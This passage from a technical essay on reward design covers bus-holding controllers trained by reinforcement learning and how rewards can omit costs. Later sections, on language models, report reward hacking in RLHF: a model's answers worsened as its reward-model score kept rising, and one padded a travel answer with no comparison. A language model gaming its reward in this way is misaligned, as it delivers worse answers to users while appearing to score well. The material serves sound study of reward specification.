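The second reward in the table doesn't penalize holding. Suppose the scheduled headway is six minutes and a bus has gaps of four minutes ahead and eight behind. With times in seconds, the reward is −240, or −260 if the gaps are far enough off target to trigger an extra penalty. Evening out the gaps raises the reward to zero, whether the bus is empty or full.

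The reward in *Robust Dynamic Bus Control* does charge for holding. It equals

−0.8 × (s/H)² − 0.2 × a

where s/H is the standard deviation of the headways divided by their mean, and a is the length of the hold as a fraction of the maximum. The longest hold therefore costs as much as an increase of 0.25 in (s/H)². On the first route in that study, where the mean headway is 874 seconds, the wait formula puts such an increase at 109 seconds of extra waiting per passenger. The reward makes this trade at the same rate however many people are on the bus.

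A cost can also drop out when researchers choose which version of an agent to keep. Dong and Gayah include a bonus for short holds in their reward, but they select the version with the least headway variation in validation runs and break ties by the number of bunching events, without considering holding time.

### Counting passengers' time without getting them there

None of the six rewards has a term for unfinished trips. Zhang and colleagues found that this omission can matter even when a reward counts both waiting and riding time. During development, some versions of their controller reduced total passenger time but exceeded the team's limit on unfinished trips.

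The reward subtracts two points for each second a passenger waits and one for each second a passenger rides, until the simulation ends. Suppose someone will reach a stop five minutes before the end, and the last bus could pick them up if it waited an extra minute. With twenty people on board, waiting subtracts 1,200 points. Leaving the person behind subtracts only 600, because the reward doesn't include their wait after the simulation ends. The reward is therefore higher if the bus leaves.

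The researchers simulated 12 bus services, counting each direction separately, with 389 scheduled trips. Each run lasted 6 hours 40 minutes, and the controller could hold a bus for up to a minute at each stop. They first trained five agents on about 3.3 million recorded decisions from 240 runs. The agents then continued training in a simpler, faster simulator.

Zhang and colleagues also adjusted the agents' choices with fixed rules. One set of rules shortened most holds, some to an eighth of what the agent proposed, but allowed longer ones at certain headways. It also set a minimum hold of 20 seconds for some lightly loaded buses with no bus behind them. Between one and five hours into the run, a further rule held such a bus for a minute if it had a bus ahead and was no more than a quarter full, and if passengers were still arriving.

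The final test used ten new sets of random conditions, each at three levels of demand. With nine kinds of controller and five trained agents for each, this made 1,350 runs. The table gives the averages for three of the controllers:

| Controller | Weighted time per passenger (s) | Trips completed | Unfinished passengers per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents alone | 2,623 | 96.45% | 610 |
| With adjusted holds | 2,485 | 96.19% | 655 |
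| With adjusted holds and the one-minute rule | 2,393 | 96.65% | 578 |

The first two rows show the gap in the reward. Adjusting the holds reduced passengers' weighted time by 138 seconds but left 45 more people with unfinished journeys. The researchers made this adjustment, so it isn't an example of an agent exploiting the gap, but it shows that a change can improve everything the reward counts while fewer people reach their destinations.

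The one-minute rule then improved both measures in all ten sets of conditions, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand tests if the rule made no difference. The benefit was largest when demand was 25% above normal, when the rule saved 148 seconds per passenger and left 140 fewer journeys unfinished. At 25% below normal, it saved 40 seconds per passenger and left 21 fewer journeys unfinished. Zhang and colleagues suggest that without the hold, a nearly empty last bus moves on too soon, so later passengers have no bus to catch.

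The missing term can't be the whole explanation, because the rule also saved time that the reward already counted. An agent that optimised the reward well would have had a reason to make at least some of these holds. But the agent had few chances to learn them from the recorded decisions, since fewer than 4% of the recorded holds in the situations the rule covers lasted 30 seconds or more.

Unlike a headway-only reward, this one left out a benefit of holding instead of a cost, so it favoured holding too little.

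The final test did not include a controller that never holds buses, so it can't show whether passengers were better off overall than with no intervention. The researchers had planned only one formal test, the comparison between the last two rows, and all the evidence comes from simulation.

### Checking a reward before training

A designer can find some gaps without training anything. Knox and colleagues devised eight checks and applied them to rewards from 19 papers on self-driving cars, ten of which they examined closely. A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a problem, while failing any of the other four is only a warning.

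| Problem to look for | Result |
|---|---|
| Rewarding behaviour instead of outcomes | 13 of 19 papers, and arguably two more |
| Ranking outcomes differently from people | 7 of 9 rewards ranked a crash above staying parked |
| Accepting too much risk | All 9 rewards |
| Loopholes that agents learn to exploit | No catastrophic cases, but one milder one |
| Missing costs or benefits | No count given |
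| Counting the same thing twice | No count given |
| Tuning the reward by trial and error | All 8 papers whose authors described their process |
| Incomplete description of the problem | 9 of 10 papers |

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Most people would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine rewards the researchers could calculate scored the crashing car higher.

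The same method can expose a missing holding cost. Suppose one bus service has perfectly even headways but holds every bus for a minute at every stop, while another has headways that vary by a few seconds and never holds a bus. If the designer would choose the second but the first scores higher on the reward, the reward is missing a cost the designer cares about.

A reward can rank outcomes correctly and still trade them off badly. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a successful drive earns 10, staying parked earns zero and a crash loses 50. This reward passes the second check, but five successful drives make up for one crash. If each full trip is 10 km and crashes happen halfway, driving has a higher expected reward than staying parked once the car can average more than 55 km between crashes.

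Knox and colleagues ran this calculation on the nine rewards. Even the strictest reward would have allowed about 2,000 times as many crashes as they roughly estimated for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

Designers might keep the crash penalty low on purpose, because an agent penalized too heavily for crashing early in training may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start with a more competent policy, or raise the penalty to its proper level as the agent improves.

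Muslimani and colleagues turn the ranking check into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person compares pairs of outcomes, and the designer checks whether the reward ranks each pair the same way. If there are no ties, the score is

(pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs

Complete agreement gives 1 and complete disagreement gives −1. Four bus services form six pairs, so one reversed pair gives (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. The full formula also adjusts for ties.

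They tested the score with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, who chose between rewards for a small simulated task. The practitioners picked a reward that led to good behaviour 41% more often with the score than with the rewards alone. The result is encouraging, but the study was small and covered only one simple task.

The score can miss an omitted cost if the examples don't vary in that cost. If all four bus services involve the same amount of holding, a headway-only reward could score a perfect 1. The score also weights every reversed pair equally, so a minor disagreement about spacing counts as much as ranking a crash above a safe trip.

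### Checking what the agent does

After training, the simplest test is to compare the agent with doing nothing on every cost the designer can measure, including those left out of the reward. *Robust Dynamic Bus Control* does this on four routes, comparing learned controllers with no control on holding times, waiting times, journey times, the buses' own travel times and how evenly passengers spread across buses. Its main method produced the most regular service but moderately increased travel time.

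Dong and Gayah also include a no-holding baseline, but their comparison leaves out riding time, so it doesn't show whether holding saves passengers time overall. On a campus route with 13 stops, their best agent cut the average wait from 3.85 to 2.57 minutes, a saving of 77 seconds, and held buses for an average of 25 seconds per decision. A passenger who sits through more than three average holds loses more time than the shorter wait saves, unless steadier running makes up the difference.

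Beating no control is a weak test when the uncontrolled service is very poor. The headway-only agent passed it easily on Yu and colleagues' invented loop, and only a comparison with the simple headway rule showed that trips were still longer than necessary.

Designers often use such results to adjust the reward and train again. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) found through experiments that this can fit the reward too closely to one learning algorithm and its settings. They found similar evidence when they observed experts designing rewards.

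The experts also tended to judge each action separately, although an agent maximises the total reward over time. A 15-second hold may look harmless at one stop, but repeating it at 27 stops adds almost seven minutes to the trip.

Knox and colleagues still consider it reasonable to change a reward when the designer has learned more about what they want by watching the agent. If a designer sees in the records that a full bus was held repeatedly, and realises that those passengers' time matters, adding riding time corrects the reward. If the designer instead adjusts the weights until one agent happens to behave well, the reward may still omit that cost, and the next agent may exploit the omission.

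## Adding an explicit penalty for the missing cost

Once a designer knows which cost is missing, the obvious fix is to subtract a penalty for it from the reward. The designer then has to decide what to penalize and how heavily. A penalty that is too large can do as much harm as leaving the cost out, and even a reasonable one can make it harder for the agent to learn.

### A reward with a charge for holding

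Wang and Sun (2021), in *Reducing Bus Bunching with Asynchronous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give each bus this reward when it reaches the next stop:

reward = −(1 − w) × (s/H)² − w × a

As before, (s/H)² is the unevenness of the headways and a is the hold as a fraction of the maximum. The weight w ranges from 0, where the reward covers only headways, to 1, where the best policy is never to hold. Wang and Sun include the second term because holding lengthens passengers' trips and adds to the operator's service hours. They set w to 0.2 to prioritize even headways, and *Robust Dynamic Bus Control* later used the same formula and weight.

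The controller was trained on one route and tested on three others without retraining. The table compares it with an older learning method and with a fixed rule that uses only the gap ahead. Each cell lists results for the three test routes in order, and the changes are relative to no holding.

| Controller | Average hold (s) | Change in waiting (s) | Change in time on board (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
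| Fixed rule | 67, 67, 68 | −87, −70, −36 | +614, +780, +480 |
| Wang and Sun's controller | 42, 40, 41 | −166, −161, −127 | +251, +336, +192 |
| Older learning method | 37, 35, 36 | −132, −145, −111 | +202, +223, +130 |

The paper labels the last column passengers' journey time in one place and travel time in another. The averages without holding are between 18 and 24 minutes, but buses would need at least 37 minutes to cover these routes at the simulator's top speed, so the figures are almost certainly passengers' time on board.

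If a second of waiting counts the same as a second of riding, all three controllers made trips worse on every route. Wang and Sun's controller helps passengers only if a second of waiting counts as more than about 1.5 seconds of riding on the first and third routes, and about 2.1 on the second. If waiting counts double, their controller helps passengers on the first and third routes and slightly harms them on the second, while the older controller helps on all three. Their controller reduced waiting the most, but the older one held buses for less time and left passengers better off overall.

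This suggests that a weight of 0.2 was too low for the passengers on these routes, though poor transfer from the training route could also explain some of the extra holding.

### Charging by the second or by the passenger

The two-term reward penalizes only the length of a hold, but the cost to passengers is that length multiplied by the number of people on board.

In the earlier five-stop example, holding a bus for h minutes saves 40h − 10h² passenger-minutes of waiting. Suppose half the buses carry 10 people and half carry 30. The best flat penalty is 20 passenger-minutes for each minute held, which matches the average load. With that penalty, the agent holds every bus for one minute, gaining 20 passenger-minutes on the emptier buses and nothing on the fuller ones. If the penalty instead counts each passenger on board, the agent holds the emptier buses for a minute and a half, gaining 22.5,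 and the fuller ones for half a minute, gaining 2.5. The average gain rises from 10 to 12.5.

In the quadratic model, the best flat charge loses, on average, the variance of the number on board divided by 2b, where b is the rate at which the benefit of further holding falls. The loss is zero if every bus is equally full. But bunching makes loads uneven, and the bus that needs holding is usually running close behind another and so has picked up fewer people. A flat charge based on the average load therefore over-penalizes many of the holds that delay the fewest passengers.

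Wang and Sun give their agent the number of passengers on board, but their penalty for holding a bus doesn't depend on it. Rodriguez and colleagues' Chicago reward counts the people already on board, as well as those who catch a held bus instead of waiting for the next one and those at later stops who wait longer for it. Their agent also receives the estimated load and the estimated number of people boarding as separate inputs, so it can distinguish a full bus from a busy stop.

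Some costs depend only on how long the bus is held. If a bus and its driver cost $90 an hour and an hour of a passenger's time is worth $15, holding an empty bus costs as much as delaying six passengers. The full penalty for each second of holding would then be the number of passengers on board plus six.

The shape of the charge matters too. Wang uses a version of the two-term reward from earlier work:

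reward = 0.6 × exp(−|gap ahead − gap behind|) + 1.0 × exp(−hold)

The second term is a bonus that shrinks as the hold gets longer. If the formula takes the hold in seconds, the first second lowers the bonus by 0.63, but after the first few seconds, holding longer barely changes it. Extending a hold from 10 seconds to the maximum of 180 lowers it by less than 0.0001. If the formula instead takes the hold as a fraction of the maximum, the bonus falls by the same 0.63 over the full 180 seconds. The paper gives the maximum in seconds, though Wang may have rescaled the times before applying the formula.

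### Setting the weight

In the quadratic model, an agent that pays w for each minute of holding, when the true cost is c, holds for (a − w)/b minutes instead of (a − c)/b. The designer loses

(w − c)²/(2b)

Setting the penalty to zero loses c²/(2b), and so does setting it to twice the true cost. Any penalty between those two values is better than none, and a penalty of half the true cost removes three quarters of the loss. A rough estimate of the cost is therefore well worth including.

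Once w exceeds a, the agent never holds the bus, so a higher charge changes nothing and the formula no longer applies. The loss is then whatever the best hold would have gained. In the example with 30 people on board, never holding loses 2.5 passenger-minutes, while omitting the charge loses 22.5. With 10 on board, those numbers are reversed. A designer who is unsure of the weight should set it high when the best policy is to hold very little, and low when holding is clearly useful.

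To compare waiting with riding, a designer can use surveys in which people choose between trips. Suppose one trip has a 10-minute wait and a 20-minute ride, and another has a 5-minute wait and a 28-minute ride. A rider who chooses the second accepts eight more minutes on board to avoid five at the stop, so that person minds a minute of waiting at least as much as 1.6 minutes of riding. Researchers estimate an average rate from many such choices, and planners often count a minute of waiting as about two minutes of riding. The average can still be wrong for a particular line, since waiting in the rain is worse than waiting under a shelter, and standing in a crowded bus is worse than sitting in a quiet one.

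The wait formula can turn such a rate into a weight for the two-term reward. Suppose that m people board at each stop, n people are on board during a hold, the longest hold is T, and a minute of waiting counts as v minutes of riding. For each visit to a stop, the cost that depends on control is roughly

v × m × (H/2) × (s/H)² + n × T × a

This has the same two terms as the reward, so w/(1 − w) should equal nT divided by vmH/2. With buses six minutes apart, six people boarding at each stop and a one-minute limit on holds, the weight should be:

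| People on board | Waiting counts the same as riding | Waiting counts double |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| 30 | 0.63 | 0.45 |

A weight of 0.2 suits this line only if the buses are fairly empty and waiting counts double. With longer headways the right weight is lower, because the same relative unevenness makes each passenger wait longer. The calculation also omits the time that evenly spaced buses save by loading faster, which is another reason to treat the result as a starting point.

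Designers can also train agents with several weights and compare the results. Shen and colleagues tried weights from 0.001 to 0.02 in a reward that subtracts the standard deviation of the spacings and a penalty for holding. This reward measures unevenness on a different scale from the one that used 0.2, so the weights can't be compared directly or reused from one paper to the other.

Very even headways required much more holding. One policy that Shen and colleagues trained held buses for an average of 18 seconds, and its headways had a standard deviation of 111 seconds. Another held them for 28 seconds and reduced the standard deviation to 98. If the buses run five minutes apart, the wait formula implies that the second policy saves each passenger another 4.5 seconds of waiting but adds ten seconds of holding at each stop. The route has 43 stops, so most riders would probably lose more time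 to the extra holding than they would save in waiting.

A designer can train with several weights to see which outcomes are available, but choosing among them still requires deciding how much each second is worth. Some methods instead adjust the weight during training until the average hold meets a limit, which the designer has to choose.

### When the penalty stops the agent from learning

Yu and colleagues added a holding penalty to the headway-only reward and trained the agent again. Neither this reward nor the one based on total travel time, which in principle needs no separate penalty, worked well:

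| Reward | Average trip on the loop (s) | Hold on the loop (s) | Hold on Line 1 (s) | Hold on Line 52 (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headways only | 1,395 | 14.02 | 16.28 | 22.76 |
| Headways and a holding penalty | 1,562 | 8.48 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Total travel time | 2,353 | 89.67 | 1.46 | 1.58 |

On the loop, the penalty reduced holding but made the average trip 167 seconds longer. Results also varied much more between test runs, with a standard deviation of 238 seconds instead of 71. The same trained agent seems to have kept the buses apart in some runs and let them bunch in others. On the two Beijing lines, the penalty stopped nearly all holding, and trips took as long as they did with no control.

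Yu and colleagues think the agent avoided the penalty by holding too rarely and settled on a poor policy. This is plausible because the penalty applies at once, while much of the benefit of even headways comes later. The agent also begins by choosing at random, so many of its early holds are badly timed and incur the penalty with no benefit. The share of random choices falls during training, to only 2% after 50 of the 70 episodes. By then the agent may have had little experience of useful holds.

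A penalty that was too high would have the same effect, since never holding would then be the best policy under the reward. The results can't separate these explanations. A designer could test them by running the fixed headway rule and comparing the total reward it would earn with that of never holding. If the rule scores higher, the reward favours holding and the agent has failed to learn it. If never holding scores higher, the penalty may be too high.

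The travel-time reward failed for a different reason. The agent receives the result of a hold only after passengers board or get off, by which time the bus may have passed several stops and other buses may have affected the trip. If nobody boards or gets off at a stop, the agent receives no signal there. The agent also discounts later rewards by 5% for each decision in between. A full 90-second hold takes 18 decisions, and a reward delayed by that many counts for about 40% of its value.

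The opposite results on the loop and the real lines suggest that the agent learned little about when holding helps. The timing of the reward may also have encouraged long holds on the loop. In this simulator nobody can board or get off during a hold, so holding a bus delays the penalty for its passengers' time. Later penalties count for less, so delaying them can look like an improvement. The timing wouldn't explain why the agent rarely held buses in Beijing.

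### A reward written by GPT-4

Yu and colleagues used travel time to judge the finished policy rather than to reward the agent during training, and had GPT-4 revise the reward based on the result. The delay no longer mattered because this procedure needs only one travel-time figure for each trained agent.

GPT-4 wrote a reward function as code. The researchers trained an agent on it, tested the agent, and gave the results to GPT-4, which suggested improvements and rewrote the code. They repeated this ten times. GPT-4's instructions already warned that excessive holding would lengthen passengers' trips, so it did not have to discover the missing cost.

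The final reward for the two Beijing lines has five terms. The table shows what each term contributes when a bus with 30 people on board is held for another five seconds. In this example, the bus is at a stop used by one line, 1,100 metres behind the bus ahead and 2,200 metres in front of the bus behind, and both of those buses are moving at 5.5 metres per second.

| Term | Calculation | Contribution |
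|---|---|---|
| Spacing | Subtract the difference between each gap and 1,650 metres | +55 compared with leaving |
| Less variation | Add ten times any fall in the standard deviation of the gaps | +81 |
| Holding | Subtract the square of the seconds added to the hold | −25 |
| Passengers' delay | Subtract the seconds held so far × people on board ÷ 50 | −3 at first, −54 at 90 seconds |
| Long holds | Increase the holding charge by half after 60 seconds | −12.5 more |

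Some of these terms don't work as the comments in the code describe. The holding charge is supposed to rise faster than the hold, but every decision adds exactly five seconds, so the charge is always 25 until the 60-second mark. The passenger term does grow faster than the hold. With 30 people on board, it subtracts 63 points in total for a 30-second hold and 513 for a 90-second hold. That is about eight times the penalty, although each passenger loses only three times as many seconds.

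The variation term is also flawed because it always uses four gaps, two to buses on the same line and two to buses on the other line. At a stop that only one line uses, the code sets the other line's two gaps to zero but still includes them in the standard deviation. In the example, this reduces the bonus from 275 to 81.

At shared stops, the spacing term also has a target gap of 1,650 metres to the buses of the other line. If the gaps to the other line's buses ahead and behind are both shorter than that, holding the bus lengthens the gap ahead and shortens the gap behind by the same amount, so this part of the penalty doesn't change. It therefore gives the agent no reason to place a bus midway between two buses of the other line.

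The reward still produced the shortest average trips on the two lines. It combines a benefit for better spacing with penalties for time and passengers. Tests on the finished agents could rule out versions that performed badly for any reason.

### How much the checks mattered

In the single-line test, a new reward passed if the average trip was no more than 10% longer than under the previous reward. If it failed, GPT-4 revised the earlier reward again, using the failed version as an example of what to avoid.

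This test is loose because a tenth of the average trip is more than two minutes, while the best GPT-4 reward beat the headway-only reward by only 52 seconds. A reward can also pass while making trips slightly longer, and several such increases could add up. When Yu and colleagues repeated the procedure with Google's older Gemini 1.0 Pro model, the final agent never held a bus.

They also removed parts of the procedure to see which ones mattered. These are the average trips on the loop in one test run:

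| Version | Average trip (s) | Average hold (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Full procedure, starting from the headway-only reward | 1,331 | 14.63 |
| Full procedure, starting from nothing | 1,336 | 13.55 |
| Headway-only reward | 1,444 | 21.41 |
| No acceptance test | 1,512 | 35.36 |
| No separate analysis of the results | 1,544 | 25.62 |

Without either check, the rewards GPT-4 wrote were worse than the headway-only reward they were meant to improve. Both agents also held buses longer, despite a warning against it in the instructions.

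The size of these differences is uncertain because they come from a single run that was unusually favourable to the full procedure. In that run, the version that started from nothing beat the headway-only reward by 108 seconds, but over 30 runs its advantage was only 22 seconds, and the fixed headway rule outperformed both. Only the version that started from the headway-only reward narrowly beat the rule.

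### Charging language models for length

The same choices arise when developers want a language model to produce less text. The simplest reward function gives points for a correct answer and subtracts a fixed amount for each token.

In the earlier invented example, saving 10,000 tokens is worth one percentage point of accuracy to the user. The table shows what the model would choose under different token penalties. The last column is accuracy minus the true cost of the tokens.

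| Charge per 10,000 tokens (points) | Tokens used | Accuracy | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40,000 | 88.5% | 84.5 |
| 1 | 20,000 | 88% | 86 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 86% | 85 |
| 15 | 5,000 | 80% | 79.5 |

Any penalty between 0.25 and 2 would lead to the best choice, 20,000 tokens, so the designer doesn't need a precise figure, but a penalty of 15 is much worse than none.

Developers have also tried charges that compare answers to the same question, since a hard problem may need more reasoning than an easy one. The Chinese company Moonshot AI described one in its 2025 report on the model Kimi k1.5. The model writes several answers, and each gets a length score:

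0.5 − (its length − the shortest length)/(the longest length − the shortest length)

The shortest answer scores 0.5 and the longest scores −0.5. Moonshot multiplies the score by a weight and adds the result to the reward for correct answers. Wrong answers receive the score only when it is negative, so a short wrong answer earns no bonus.

The penalty per token depends on how widely the answers vary in length. The longest answer's length score is one point below the shortest's, whether the answers range from 2,000 to 10,000 tokens or only from 2,000 to 2,100. When the range is narrow, the model can therefore face strong pressure to remove a few sentences that barely inconvenience the user.

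Moonshot also found that a length penalty could slow early training, so it first trained the model without one and added the penalty later. The same order might help a bus agent, which could learn to even out the headways before the designer adds a penalty for holding.

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, use a different safeguard. A correct answer earns 1 − α × f, where α is a weight below 1 and f rises from zero to one as the answer gets longer relative to other correct answers to the same question. A wrong answer earns nothing, whatever its length. Even a very long correct answer therefore scores higher than a short wrong one. They report that this method greatly reduces computing costs while preserving most of the accuracy.

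If the penalty applies to everything the model writes, it encourages the model to leave out explanations and warnings that the user wanted. Penalizing only the reasoning before the answer avoids this, but shorter reasoning may leave people with less to check when the answer is wrong.

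## Capping rewards and actions

A designer who adds a penalty has to know which cost is missing and roughly how much it matters. A cap can limit the damage without that knowledge. If a reward term is capped, the agent stops earning more from it once the result is good enough. A cap on actions limits what the agent can do. For example, with a maximum holding time, a bus held at a stop leaves when the time runs out, even if a longer hold would earn more reward.

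### A dead zone and a maximum hold

Clipping replaces any reward above a ceiling with the ceiling. A saturating curve keeps rising, but by less and less. A dead zone is a range around the target in which the reward stays the same, so an agent gains no extra reward for improving headways that are already good enough.

The earlier five-stop example, with thirty people on board, shows how a dead zone differs from a maximum hold. The headway-only agent holds a bus until the gaps ahead and behind are equal. With a two-minute dead zone, it earns the full reward once the gaps are within two minutes of each other. With a one-minute maximum hold, it still aims for equal gaps but must release the bus after a minute. The table shows the net gain in passenger-minutes, followed by the length of the hold.

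| Difference between the gaps | No bound | Dead zone | One-minute cap | Best hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | −20 (1 min) | 0 (none) | −20 (1 min) | 0 (none) |
| 4 minutes | −20 (2 min) | 0 (1 min) | 0 (1 min) | 2.5 (0.5 min) |
| 8 minutes | 40 (4 min) | 60 (3 min) | 40 (1 min) | 62.5 (2.5 min) |

The dead zone prevents the hold in the first row, which does only harm, and keeps most of the useful hold in the last row. The cap leaves the harmful hold unchanged and cuts the useful one to a quarter of its length. With only ten people on board, the cap would halve the gain from correcting the eight-minute difference, from 120 passenger-minutes to 60.

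The dead-zone results assume that the agent releases the bus as soon as the reward stops rising, but the reward gives it no reason to. When the gaps differ by four minutes, any hold between one and three minutes earns the same reward, and a three-minute hold loses 60 passenger-minutes. The reward is bounded but still omits this cost. A very small penalty for holding would fix this, and its exact size would hardly matter because the rest of the reward is constant inside the dead zone. The width of the zone matters more, because if it is too wide, the agent ignores differences that will grow at later stops.

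A cap on each hold doesn't limit the total holding time. Suppose traffic creates a new two-minute difference before each of eight control stops, which are five stops apart. The headway-only agent holds the bus for the full minute at each one. Thirty people who ride the whole way lose 240 passenger-minutes in total, while people waiting at the stops save only 80.

Yu and colleagues' 90-second cap still allowed about 40 minutes of holding on Line 52, so it did not stop their headway-only agent from lengthening trips there.

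A bounded reward can also fail to level off in the right place. Dong and Gayah's spacing term never exceeds 1, but it still rewards the agent for perfecting the gaps.

### The Chicago trials

Rodriguez and colleagues combined action limits with a reward that counted passengers' waiting and riding time in Chicago. The agent recommended holds in steps of 30 seconds. If a bus was already going to leave more than five minutes late, the system recommended no hold. Because each hold makes a bus later, this rule also limits how much holding can build up along a route. Another rule shortened excessive holds.

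The supervisors' app also offered the half-the-difference rule as a fallback. Supervisors passed the instructions on to drivers in person. Since drivers might not follow them exactly, the researchers had trained the agent in simulations where drivers carried out between half and all of each hold.

The first trial ran on Route 81 for five weekdays in October 2022, during the morning and afternoon peaks. Driver shortages were forcing the operator to cancel 15% to 25% of the day's trips. A supervisor at one terminal adjusted departure times to spread out the remaining buses, and could send them up to four minutes early. The second trial ran on Route 66 for two weeks in November 2023, with holding at stops along the route during the afternoon peak. For each trial, the researchers used the two weeks before it as the baseline:

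| Measure | Route 81, morning | Route 81, afternoon | Route 66, afternoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait (minutes) | 7.25 to 6.62 (−8.7%) | 8.28 to 6.63 (−19.9%) | 5.13 to 4.83 (−5.8%) |
| 90th-percentile run time (minutes) | 59.9 to 57.1 | 61.8 to 60.7 | 71.9 to 71.2 |
| 90th-percentile passenger load | 56.0 to 54.0 | 65.0 to 54.9 | 60.0 to 56.7 |
| Trips per day in the period | 20.7 to 21.2 | 20.9 to 22.2 | 43.3 to 41.7 |

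A comparison like this can show that service improved, but other things may have changed at the same time. On Route 81, more buses ran during the trial. If the extra afternoon trips had shortened every gap in proportion, they would explain about half a minute of the 1.65-minute fall in waiting. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore also compared days with similar numbers of trips. Afternoon waits were six to seven minutes on every trial day, down from seven to nine minutes before.

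The operator had also assigned an extra supervisor to Route 81 for the trial, and the researchers had already noticed that the usual afternoon supervisor managed departures less well than the morning one. Some of the gain may have come from closer supervision rather than from the agent's advice.

The evidence from Route 66 is stronger. Waits fell even though fewer buses ran. They were shorter from the holding points to the end of the route, but the same as before or worse at earlier stops. Better weather or lighter traffic would probably have shortened waits at the earlier stops too.

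Drivers often didn't follow the instructions. On Route 81, supervisors adjusted 80 departures, and 28 drivers (35%) left within 45 seconds of the time they were given. On Route 66, drivers followed 99 of 174 holding instructions, or 56.9%. The Route 66 figure may be a little high, because the researchers counted a driver as complying if the bus stayed unusually long at the stop, and a tenth of buses with no instruction would also have met that standard.

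Drivers complied less when the instruction was further from the timetable, and those who ignored instructions tended to have more years of service. Some drivers worried that leaving late would shorten their break. Rodriguez and colleagues cite a 2015 simulation in which 50% compliance still achieved 88% of the possible benefit, but that result assumed every bus was equally likely to comply. When the same buses always ignored instructions, the benefit fell substantially. The link between ignoring instructions and length of service suggests that Chicago may have been closer to this second case.

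The trials did not measure how long passengers spent on board. Run times on Route 66 include the holds, but the average could have risen even though the 90th percentile fell. On Route 81, holding took place at the terminal, probably before the measured run began. The researchers also calculated waits from headways, using the wait formula, instead of observing passengers. So the trials are reasonable evidence of shorter waits, but they can't show whether the average passenger arrived sooner. They also can't show how much the limits contributed, because the agent never ran without them.

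### Bounded rewards for language models

Developers often train a language model on scores from a reward model, a second model trained on pairs of answers to predict which one people prefer. The score usually has no upper limit. An answer can get a very high score by exploiting the reward model's mistakes, so capping the reward is a natural thing to try.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared several ways of doing this. They propose a reward that is bounded, rises quickly at first and then levels off:

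reward = 1/(1 + exp(−(r − r₀)))

Here r is the score of the new answer and r₀ is the score of a reference answer from the model before this training. Equal scores give a reward of 0.5. A lead of two points raises the reward to 0.88 and a lead of four raises it to 0.98, so another two points would add less than 0.02. The formula gives the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the new answer to the reference.

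They trained Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, on about 33,000 examples. Another language model then compared its answers with those of the starting model. The win rates below include an adjustment for the length of the answers:

| Treatment of the score | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.1% |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running average | 0% |
| Rescaled between the lowest and highest scores so far | 67.0% |
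| The levelling-off formula | 70.8% |

With the unchanged score, the reward kept rising as the answers got worse. In a similar experiment, a model asked to compare the prices of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas described beaches and resorts at length but gave no comparison.

Clipping around the running average probably failed because the ceiling rose with the model's scores, so the model could always get more reward by scoring higher. In a separate test, lowering a fixed ceiling reduced the problem. The rescaled reward also depends on a moving range, and its win rate fell during a second pass through the training data. The levelling-off formula kept a high win rate throughout.

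Part of this improvement comes from stabilizing the training method's critic, a network that learns to predict rewards, rather than from weakening the incentive to exploit the reward model. Fu and colleagues found that very large rewards make the critic's predictions unstable. The formula helped less with a method that has no critic. With one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, it ended slightly behind the unchanged score, with a win rate of about 81% compared with 84%. Fu and colleagues also acknowledge that the formula does little to improve a model's best result during training. Its main advantage is that performance stays high for longer, which gives developers more time to stop training.

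A levelling-off curve also preserves the ranking of answers to any one question, so a padded answer that scored higher than a concise one still does. The curve reduces the extra reward for padding, which helps when another part of training counteracts that reward, such as a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Otherwise, training still favours the padded answer.

A ceiling can also hide real differences between good answers and excellent ones. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) instead tries to make the top of the scale more accurate. It grades answers with written criteria and refines the criteria by comparing strong, varied answers. In health and finance tests, models trained on the initial criteria peaked early and declined quickly, while those trained on the refined criteria performed well for much longer before they also declined.

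A designer who caps a reward also has to choose where to put the ceiling. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) proves that a reward based on a threshold is optimal in its model of the problem, but the best threshold differs from prompt to prompt. The paper finds each one by repeatedly halving a range of possible values. The threshold still depends on the scores the model is given, so choosing it well doesn't recover a cost that those scores leave out.

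### Accepting a good enough result

Satisficing means accepting an option that meets a set standard instead of searching for the best one. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies this to language models by requiring answers to score above a threshold on a harmlessness scale instead of maximizing the score. In one test, about 90% of answers that scored above −12 were harmless, so the paper proposes −12 as the threshold. It suggests using GPT-4's comparisons of answers to choose the threshold in advance.

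A threshold doesn't determine which acceptable option the agent should choose, just as a dead zone doesn't determine when to release the bus. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes an agent that plans for its expected results to fall within a target range, then uses safety and performance criteria to choose among the plans that achieve this. A bus controller could aim for reasonably even headways and choose the plan with the least holding, but only if someone had thought to include holding time among the criteria.

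### Choosing from what people already do

Quantilizers choose an action at random from the best of those that people might ordinarily take. Jessica Taylor proposed them while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research organisation. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer starts with a base distribution, such as how often a person would choose each action. It ranks the actions by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction, q, with the same relative frequencies as in the base distribution.

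Suppose that, when the gaps differ by four minutes, supervisors don't hold the bus 40% of the time, hold it for 30 seconds 30% of the time, for a minute 20% of the time and for two minutes 10% of the time. A reward for even headways ranks these choices from longest to shortest. A quantilizer that uses the top half chooses two minutes with probability 0.2, one minute with probability 0.4 and 30 seconds with probability 0.4. In the five-stop example, the average gains in passenger-minutes are:

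| Method | Average hold (s) | Gain with 10 on board | Gain with 30 on board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the supervisors | 33 | 9.75 | −1.25 |
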